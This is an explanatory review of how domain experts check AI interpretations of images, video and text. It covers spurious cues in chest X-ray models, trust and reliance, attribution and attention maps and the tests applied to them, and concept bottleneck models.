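# Checking machine interpretations of images, video and text: explanation, trust and human oversight

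## What experts check and how a machine interpretation goes wrong

Checking a machine interpretation means deciding whether to rely on a model's output about what an image, video or text contains or means. The interpretation may be a label, a score, a marked region, a caption or an answer to a question. The checker is usually a domain expert, such as a radiologist, forensic investigator, journalist or content moderator, who does not need to know machine learning. Research on the problem comes from computer science, medicine and older engineering studies of pilots and plant operators who work with automatic controls.

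A radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a patient with a suspected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Next to the X-ray, the software displays "pneumothorax, 0.91" and a coloured patch over the upper left lung. The X-ray also shows a chest drain, a thin tube commonly used to treat the condition. The radiologist cannot see which features of the X-ray affected the score, which X-rays the developer used for training, or how often a score of 0.91 has been correct at her own hospital. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that with many deep-learning systems, radiologists may have little or no insight into how the algorithm reached its conclusion.

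Makers' documents do not always fully state a product's intended use. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* graded the public information on 14 radiology products certified for the European market and found a full statement of intended use for 11. For one of the other three, a chest product, the maker did not specify whether the software accepts frontal views, side views or both.

### From pixels and words to an answer

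A greyscale digital image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network passes the grid through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, a common type in medical imaging, the early layers slide small filters over the grid and respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The result is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called features, and the list is also known as an embedding. For video, the software typically samples frames, computes features for each and combines them over time, so it may miss an event that falls between two sampled frames. For text, it splits the words into short pieces called tokens, gives each token a list of numbers and adjusts the lists according to the neighbouring tokens.

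Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined this process inside MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model. They attached 17 small classifiers to successive stages of its image network and trained each one to detect pneumothorax. The classifiers' confidence stayed low for every group of X-rays through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks, then rose, most for X-rays that showed pneumothorax.

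In the last step of a task-specific classifier, the software multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the software outputs a label such as "pneumothorax". The developer chooses the possible labels before training, and the model can't output any others.

Foundation models, large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, changed that last step. Sun, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, place the first wave between 2017 and 2021. One of its products was CLIP, which pairs an image network with a text network; training pulls the two together until a picture and its caption have similar features. Whoever uses such a model writes the labels in ordinary words. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness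 of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models of this kind by comparing each film with two phrases, one naming the disease ("Chest Pneumothorax") and the other reading "Chest No Findings". If s₁ and s₂ are the two similarities, the probability of disease is

p = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

Hypothetical similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would give a p of 0.51. Three of the six models returned probabilities clustered around 0.5, but two of those three ranked films of sick patients above films of healthy ones acceptably well. A radiologist who takes 0.51 to mean "this film is borderline" would be misreading the system.

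Systems in the second wave, from 2022, generate sentences. A language model receives the image's features and the user's question. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. This process does not require the words to correspond to anything in the picture.

Experts can now ask a model questions in plain language, but they have lost some ways of checking its answers. A person could follow the branches of an early decision tree by hand. Sun and colleagues note that the providers of large generative models often restrict direct access to them, which rules out any explanation method that needs the inner workings. A single accuracy figure also covers less than it used to. A hospital that knows a model does well on pneumothorax still knows little about how well it answers a question about a rib.

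### How the answer goes wrong

The drain in the radiologist's film is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no valid connection with it. A drain shows that somebody has already diagnosed and treated the patient, but the patient who most needs the software doesn't have one yet. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and others, in which a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen film from a sick patient scores higher than one from a healthy patient, and guessing gives 0.5. Sourget and colleagues found the same pattern in five of their six models, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure for rare conditions that scores chance as 0 and perfect performance as 1.

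It is harder to say how much of the gap the drain itself causes. In the MedCLIP study the gap shrank to 0.028. In both studies, another model produced the drain labels for healthy patients, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of those films by eye, three labelled "no drain" plainly had one. Films with drains may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a misleading correlation can be present in the data, and even in the model's features, without the prediction depending on it. In one tissue-slide model, an adjustment cut the AUC for identifying the source hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while disease detection fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease score seems to have depended little on the hospital.

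Classifiers can rely on spurious cues that no expert could spot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used signs of the patient's sex and race that people cannot see in brain scans.

Models can also go wrong on unfamiliar input. In PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays, Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull annotated with lung diseases. A classifier whose only labels are lung diseases has no label for an image that isn't a chest, so it returns a lung disease score anyway. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a model trained at a large teaching hospital whose scanners stamp a facility code in the corner of every film. If the code drives the prediction, the model performs well there but degrades, with no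 warning, at a district clinic whose scanner stamps a different code or none. An expert at the clinic could guard against this only by knowing what the model was built for, and *How AI should be used in radiology* found that a significant number of commercial products have incomplete or ambiguous statements about their intended use.

Sometimes the content itself is ambiguous. A blurred frame from a street camera shows a dark object in a man's hand that could equally be a phone or a gun. A system that must choose a label will output one of the two. A better model would not help much, but the frames just before and after might show which it is.

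Invented detail comes mainly from systems that generate text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took questions about images from 20 fields, removed the images and put the questions to leading models of the time, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time. The descriptions included licence plate numbers and brain nodules, and the medical ones leaned towards disease. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage because the input itself is imaginary, whereas ordinary hallucination adds a false detail to a real input. In practice, a skin photograph could fail to upload and the model could still report melanoma. The rate applies only to missing images and does not show how often models invent details about images they do receive.

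### What an explanation is for

People ask for explanations for at least four reasons, and what serves one may be useless for another.

The radiologist with one film wants to verify one output. A mark along the edge of the collapsed lung helps her because she can look there and judge for herself, even if the model based its score on the chest drain. An explanation that accurately marked the drain would show her what the model had used, but it would not help her assess the lung.

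Her head of department instead needs to learn when the model fails, which takes more than one film. Comparing the model's results on films with and without drains will show this, and doesn't require a heatmap.

To contest a decision, a patient or a person whose post a moderator has removed needs grounds that someone can answer. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* identifies the obstacle as a lack of transparency about how a developer built and validated a model and whether it transfers to a new setting. Marking parts of the input does not provide this information.

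Finally, to repair the model, the developer has to know what inside it produces the error and what a change would make worse. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing real chest X-rays, notes that existing methods can reveal a shortcut without measuring its effect on performance or removing it during training.

An explanation can therefore be good in different ways. It can be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what drove the output, which researchers have tests for. It can be plausible, meaning that a person finds it convincing. It can also improve the person's decisions. The lung mark in the example is plausible and perhaps useful, but not faithful. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reports that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task, and either over-rely on the system or refuse to use it.

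### Trust, reliance and a worked example

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still cite, explains why an expert's trust is a poor measure of success. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which leads to an intention, but the person acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and have no time to engage it, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

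People can trust an automated system too much or too little. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A model's confidence is calibrated in a different sense, when it matches the share of answers that are right. Lee and See also want trust to be specific. For example, a radiologist might reasonably trust the software on frontal films from her own department and doubt it on bedside films from elsewhere.

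Reliance has its own standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a definition that turns on telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. That gives four outcomes:

| | Expert follows the advice | Expert rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

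The table records what happened, but not why. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that the expert's agreement with the machine is no evidence that she relied on it if she would have given the same answer unaided.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence deserves, is one route into the over-reliance cell. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the bias can cause errors of omission, where nobody acts because the system raised no alarm, as well as errors of commission, where somebody follows a wrong recommendation. Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, concludes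 from a review of the research that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often insufficient to improve accuracy or reduce the bias.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. An expert sorts 100 images into two classes with advice that is right on 80 of them. She follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two classes, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the team accuracy is 76 + 8 = 84%. When the developer adds a persuasive explanation to every answer, she follows 79 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones.

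| | Without explanation | With persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 | 79 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the machine | 88 | 96 |
| Final answers right | 84 | 82 |

Her agreement with the machine rises by eight answers, but her score falls by two. She now gets three images right on which she used to overrule good advice, and gets five wrong on which she used to catch the machine's error. Anyone who counted only agreement would report a success. She still beats the machine's score of 80, but she now follows 96 of its answers and rejects only four, so she could score at most 84 even if she chose those four perfectly. This case is invented, but *From model failure to system harm* describes a real counterpart, a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased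 advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relation, and it holds a trap on the other side as well. Suppose an expert cannot tell right advice from wrong at all and follows a share A of it at random. If the advice is right at rate R, her expected score is

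A × R + (1 − A) × (1 − R)

With R at 0.8 and A at 0.7, she gets 62 of 100 images right. An explanation that only leads her to follow the machine every time raises her score to 80, even though she no longer catches any of its errors.

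## Highlighting the pixels, frames and words behind a decision

The coloured patch on the radiologist's film is an attribution map, which scores each pixel, frame or word by how much it contributed to the output. Software usually computes such maps after training, from a model that was not designed to produce explanations. Much of the recent research instead studies models that produce explanations by design. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) collected 122 studies, of which 76 concerned such models and only 20 concerned explaining a finished model. The main map methods are older than that work and differ in what they count as a contribution, so two of them can mark different parts of the same film for the same output.

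### Following the gradient

The simplest map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel, written ∂S/∂xᵢ. Developers already use gradients to train networks. One backward pass, which works from the score back to the input, gives the gradient for every pixel at once.

Maps made this way are detailed but don't distinguish well between possible labels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that gradient-based maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph looked nearly identical. Plain gradients also fail once the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although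 x alone raised the output.

Grad-CAM deals with the cat and the dog by working at the network's last convolutional layer, where features respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. This layer holds a stack of small grids, one per feature, which record where the feature occurs and how strongly. For the chosen label, the software takes the gradient of the score y with respect to each of the Z cells in a grid Aₖ and averages them, which gives one weight per feature:

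wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative total to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Because of that last step, the map leaves out evidence against the label. It is also coarse. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The software stretches the grid to the size of the image and smooths it, so a soft contour that seems to follow the edge of a lung may come from the smoothing.

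Selvaraju and colleagues also drew a box around the brightest area of each map and compared it with the object's true position. The label or the box was wrong for 56.5 percent of the photographs, compared with 61.1 percent when the maps came from plain gradients. The label was wrong for 30.4 percent.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for scores that have levelled off. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The software blends gradually from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradient at each stage, averages the results and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

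IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a network gives the radiologist's film 0.91 and a black image 0.01, the pixel scores total 0.90. Completeness fixes only the total, which could be divided among the pixels in many ways.

The choice of baseline affects each pixel's share of the credit. The first factor in the formula is xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel scores zero when the baseline is black. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so in a suspected pneumothorax a black baseline suppresses credit for the area where air has collected, even if the model relied on its darkness. The DeepLIFT method also needs a reference input. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise using knowledge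 of the subject to choose it and sometimes comparing against several references.

### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion covers one patch of the image with a plain square, runs the model again, measures how far the score falls and then moves the square along. It needs no gradients, so it works even when the provider restricts access to the model's inner workings, but each position of the square requires another run. On the cat photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced a very similar map with far less computation.

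*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many pieces at a time. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many variants of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear formula, whose coefficients form the map, to predict the model's score from which superpixels are present. Variants closer to the original get more weight in the fit. On 2016 computers, explaining one image took about ten minutes.

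For text, LIME removes words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out messages. The words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" were among those with the most weight. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would not have noticed this spurious cue.

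LIME can assign credit only to the pieces it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no superpixel is responsible. A linear formula may also fit the model badly, even for variants close to the original, but the software can measure and report how well it fits.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the features of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when feature i joins. The average of those changes is its Shapley value:

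φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of features, and S ranges over every subset of the features other than i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Fifteen superpixels give 32,768 subsets, so for most images the software has to use a sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given way of switching features on and off, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual settings do not produce these values, but they derived settings that do.

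But switching off part of an image is a problem. In principle, SHAP averages the model's output over everything the hidden part could plausibly contain, given what remains visible. The usual shortcut assumes that features are independent and fills the gap without regard to the rest of the image, so one patient's ribs may end up around another patient's lung. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations, unlike anything in the training data, would distort the scores.

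### When either of two cues is enough

A small example, which follows a diagram by Shrikumar and colleagues, shows how far the methods can differ. Let x₁ be 1 if the edge of a collapsed lung is visible and x₂ be 1 if the film shows a drain. Suppose the model's score is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The radiologist's film has both, so the input is (1, 1) and the score is 1. The baseline (0, 0), with neither, scores 0.

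The gradient is zero for both cues, because a small change to either still leaves the sum above 1. Removing one cue doesn't change the output either, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) both equal 1.

For integrated gradients, the path from the baseline to the film runs through the points (t, t), where the score is min(1, 2t). The gradient for x₁ is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives an attribution of 0.5. The drain also gets 0.5, and the two add up to 1, as completeness requires.

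The Shapley value averages over only two orders. The lung edge raises the score from 0 to 1 if it is added first and leaves it at 1 if it is added second. Its average contribution is 0.5, and the drain again gets the same.

A radiologist who covered the drain and saw the score stay at 1 might conclude that the model ignores drains. But the model would still report a pneumothorax on a later film with a drain and a fully healed lung. She could have found this out by covering the lung edge as well, or by covering both cues and then uncovering them one at a time. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the drain credit, but they also give each cue 0.5 when the model needs both. The table adds that case and one in which the weaker cue sets the score. Each cell lists the values for x₁ and x₂, with (0, 0) as the baseline.

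| Score and input | Gradient | Fall when one cue is removed | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1): either is enough | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1): both are needed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3): the weaker sets the score | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All the results in the table are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the last case themselves and say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Supporters of each method can cite a proof that it is the only one with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the proofs for integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Lundberg and Lee's proof likewise assumes a particular way of switching features off.

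### Video and text

A map for a video has a score for every region of every frame, and the software usually also condenses these into one score per frame. Some of the evidence may be in the order of the frames. For example, a clip of a hand opening a drawer shows a hand closing it when played backwards. A map that marked the hand and the drawer in every frame could be right for both clips without showing how the model told them apart.

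The frame scores can also reflect how the network processes a video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) studied VideoMamba, a network that works through the pieces of a video in sequence and keeps a running summary. They counted how often each method ranked the first frame highest in 300 clips of 16 frames each, which would happen in 6.2 percent of clips by chance. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did so in 86.7 percent, and MambaLRP, which traces the score backwards through the network, in 67.0 percent. Their own method, READ, splits the running summary into what each piece added, and ranked the first frame highest in 28.0 percent. VideoMamba also scans each clip in reverse, so the first frame comes last in that scan, right before the classifier uses the summary. A fact-checker who sees the opening frame highlighted could therefore mistake an effect of the scanning order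 for a clue about the event.

Choosing what to remove is easier with text, because it is already divided into words, and for integrated gradients the baseline can be a list of zeros in place of each word's features. Models that write their answers are harder to explain, because each word of the answer can have its own map and also depends on the words the model has already written. Part of the image may therefore influence the answer only through an intermediate sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses this for models that reason in text about images. To compare methods fairly on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the study generated one response per question, including the reasoning, and held that response fixed while each method ranked the tokens.

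Maps for these models can also depend on a second model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) used a separate vision model to divide each image into regions before scoring them. With DINOv3 as that model, the maps did 7 to 9 percent better on one measure and 10 to 15 percent better on another than with CLIP or SigLIP.

### Attention weights

Most foundation models are transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In every layer, each token collects information from the others in proportion to attention weights that add up to 1. Anyone with access to the model can display these weights as a heatmap without extra computation, and many people treat the heatmap as an explanation. Sun and colleagues, for instance, present CLIP's attention maps as a way to see how image and text contribute to its decisions.

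An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another in one part of one layer, but not what information passes between them or whether later layers use it. After a few layers, the token for a patch in the corner also carries information from the rest of the image, so a large weight on that token need not mean that the corner mattered. Attention rollout, a common remedy, combines the weights across layers to track this mixing, but it still doesn't show what information was passed. Trędowicz and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* for the point that the weights alone do not necessarily explain a model's decision faithfully.

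The image regions that receive the most attention sometimes strongly affect a model's answers. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.8 percent of questions correctly on a visual search benchmark. Masking the regions with the most attention reduced accuracy to 36.5 percent, while masking the same number of regions at random reduced it only to 77.7 percent.

Attention maps can show which parts of an image a model relies on, but a tightly focused map is little evidence that the answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of smaller open models on 3,090 questions and found a correlation of 0.001 between the concentration of attention and the correctness of the answer. Masking the 30 percent of patches with the most attention still cut accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the models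 did rely on the information there. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) trained a classifier to predict correctness from 11 features of the attention maps, using models from the same three families, and it was right only 52 to 55 percent of the time. A more elaborate probe of one architecture reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps hold some information about reliability, though probably not in a form that a person could see.

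### Testing a map against the model

A map that looks right to an expert may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputing the map each time. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but the maps did not change for Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, or for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any model or training data.

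In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the digit's shape had no relation to the shuffled labels. In the weight test, the scores that integrated gradients gave to individual pixels changed sign almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Someone judging by eye could therefore have mistaken the randomised network's map for a sensible one.

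The result of the weight test depends on the images, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but the map could still mark the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising its model changed the maps a great deal, which is not enough to support its conclusion that the marked regions are what the model sees.

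Deletion and insertion curves test how much the highlighted regions affect the model's score. In a deletion test, the software blanks out pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the model's score after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the map is good, the model's score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, and the area under each curve summarises this in one number. Trędowicz and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, separately for whole frames, for regions within frames and for both together. On COIN, a collection of instructional videos, READ scored higher than MambaLRP on frames (0.298 to 0.253) but lower on regions (0.467 to 0.564). On Kinetics-400, the collection used for the first-frame figures, the two scored almost the same on frames (0.144 and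 0.139), even though they differed greatly in how often they ranked the first frame highest.

The main weakness of these curves is that a half-blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may fall just because the image is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reduces the problem by changing only the top 10, 20 or 30 percent of pixels. A map can also score well without reflecting the model. In tests by Trędowicz and colleagues, a map that marked the centre of the picture whatever the video showed scored 0.101 for regions on one dataset, where a random map scored −0.031. When either of two cues is enough for the model's decision, a deletion curve stays flat until both are gone, so it doesn't show which one a map should have ranked first.

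Results also depend on which images are used and on the order of removal. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) compared design choices on 100 photographs that CLIP had classified correctly. *PhaseWin* (2026) also shows maps for wrong labels and missed objects, where a person checking the model needs them most. *DAVE* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so its curves are not directly comparable with the others.

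Retraining after removal avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The tester blanks out the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. But the new network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. If X-rays of a collapsed lung usually show both the lung edge and a drain, a network trained without the drains can learn the edge and lose no accuracy, even if the original depended on drains. The blanks can also reveal the answer, since a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. Training a new network for every method and every share of removed pixels also takes a lot of computation.

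Scoring maps against a known answer takes less work. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues used, a map gets a point if its brightest spot falls on the labelled object. Other versions measure how much of the map lies inside a box around the object, or on the right tile when the tester joins several photographs into a grid. All of these tests assume that a sound model uses the object and nothing else. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also marked the leaf, which may well have helped the network. If the tester draws the box around the lung edge but the model used the drain, the test will fail a map that correctly marks the drain and pass one that wrongly marks the lung edge.

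*Revisiting Sanity Checks* avoids this by deciding in advance which object determines the label, so the right answer is known. But a method that works on these constructed pictures may not work on chest X-rays. For video, Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether READ's top frame fell within the part of the clip that a person had marked as showing the action. It did in 53 to 59 percent of clips, compared with 44 to 52 percent for a random map.

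When two methods mark different regions, none of these tests can decide between them on its own. An expert with access to the model can answer a specific question more directly by covering the suspected cue, first alone and then together with the others, and checking how the score changes.

### What a faithful map leaves out

Even if a map marked exactly the region that drove the output, the model could still have misread that region. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that answer questions about images, using a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that contains the answer. In the models' deeper layers, the marked part drew much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one wrong answer, a model connected the brand name "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two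 often occur together in its training text.

Attention alone would be weak evidence that the models had used those regions. But Liu and colleagues also overlaid a mask emphasising the regions picked out by the attention maps and asked the questions again, and accuracy improved in models from four families. The marked area contained the right information, but the models had not used it fully the first time. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model attends to the correct region but then gives the object there a wrong attribute in its text.

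In the street-camera frame with the dark object, a perfectly faithful map might mark the object in the man's hand whether the model labelled it "phone" or "gun". The investigator could tell from the map that the label did not come from the man's clothing or the street behind him, but she would still have to decide what he was holding.

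## Explaining by named concepts and similar examples

With only a heatmap over the man's hand, the investigator has to guess what the model detected there. Some explanations name it, for example as "lit screen" or "trigger guard". Others show her training photographs that resemble the frame. She can compare either with the frame, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the name or the resemblance corresponds to anything the model used.

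### A label computed from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model splits the path from image to label in two. A concept detector g turns the image x into a list of scores, one per concept, and a label predictor f computes the label y from those scores alone:

y = f(g(x))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit per concept. For knee X-rays, the model predicted the severity of osteoarthritis from ten findings that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For photographs of birds, it predicted one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray models were about as accurate as a standard network. For the birds, a standard network misidentified the species in 17.5 percent of photographs, compared with 24 percent for a concept model whose attribute and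 species predictors were trained separately.

An invented pneumothorax model shows what a user can do with the scores. Its three concepts are a visible lung edge, missing lung markings beyond that edge, and a chest drain. The label predictor is

z = 3 × edge + 2 × missing markings + 3 × drain − 2, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

| | Edge | Missing markings | Drain | Probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
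| Scores from the detector | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.91 |
| User sets drain to 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.33 |
| User also sets edge to 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.85 |

The drain is there, so when the radiologist sets its value to 0, she is testing what the model would predict without it, and the label flips. When she then sets the lung edge to 1 because she can see it on the film, she is correcting the detector. Each edit changes a number inside the model. As Koh and colleagues stress, the edits show how the prediction depends on a concept, not how the concept affects the disease. They apply only to this film, and a lasting repair would require changing the model itself.

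Editing a concept has its full effect on the label only if the concepts are the only input to f. Some networks predict the concepts and the label in parallel from shared features, so changing a concept does not change the label.

Researchers often test edits by letting software supply the correct values. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) took images from the 20 classes its model most often got wrong, added the top-ranked concept of the true class to each image's caption, and raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points. However, making that edit requires already knowing the true class. Correct values also do not always help. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) simulated corrections in CONVAD, a system that inspects manufactured products. Detection improved for most products but got worse for transistors and toothbrushes,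 which had few concepts.

### When a score carries more than its name

In a concept bottleneck model, the developer chooses the concept names and annotators decide which images they apply to. Training determines the scores, however, and a score can carry information that the name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two bird species both have curved beaks, but the "curved beak" detector gives one scores around 0.97 and the other around 0.92. The classifier f can then use that difference to distinguish the species, even though the name applies to both.

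*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of this, task leakage, as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉᵢ is the model's version of a concept, Cᵢ is the true concept and Y is the label. A score can also leak information about other concepts, so that "curved beak" partly reports the colour of the wing.

How a developer trains the two parts affects how far the scores can drift from their names. If f learns from the annotators' concept values, it can't exploit peculiarities of the detector's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise

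label error + λ × concept error

A small λ lets the concepts change in whatever way improves the label prediction. In the bird experiment, joint training reduced the species error from 24 to 19.9 percent.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined how much of the accuracy on these bird photographs the concepts can account for. They gave classifiers only the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph, and the best classifier named the species correctly 37.5 percent of the time, compared with more than 70 percent for widely used concept models. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a single online worker annotated each photograph and yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree that a network can detect. But when they restricted the network so that each feature came from a small patch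 of the image, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch. Even with this restriction, the network used the bird's head as a stand-in for attributes of its body, wings and tail.

The labels are part of the problem. Koh and colleagues dealt with noisy annotations by taking a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same attributes, including those not visible in the photograph. These species-wide labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs, but the 2020 concept detectors matched the species-wide labels about 97 percent of the time. A detector that relied only on what is visible could not match them that often, so the detectors must, at least in part, recognise the species and fill in its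 usual attributes.

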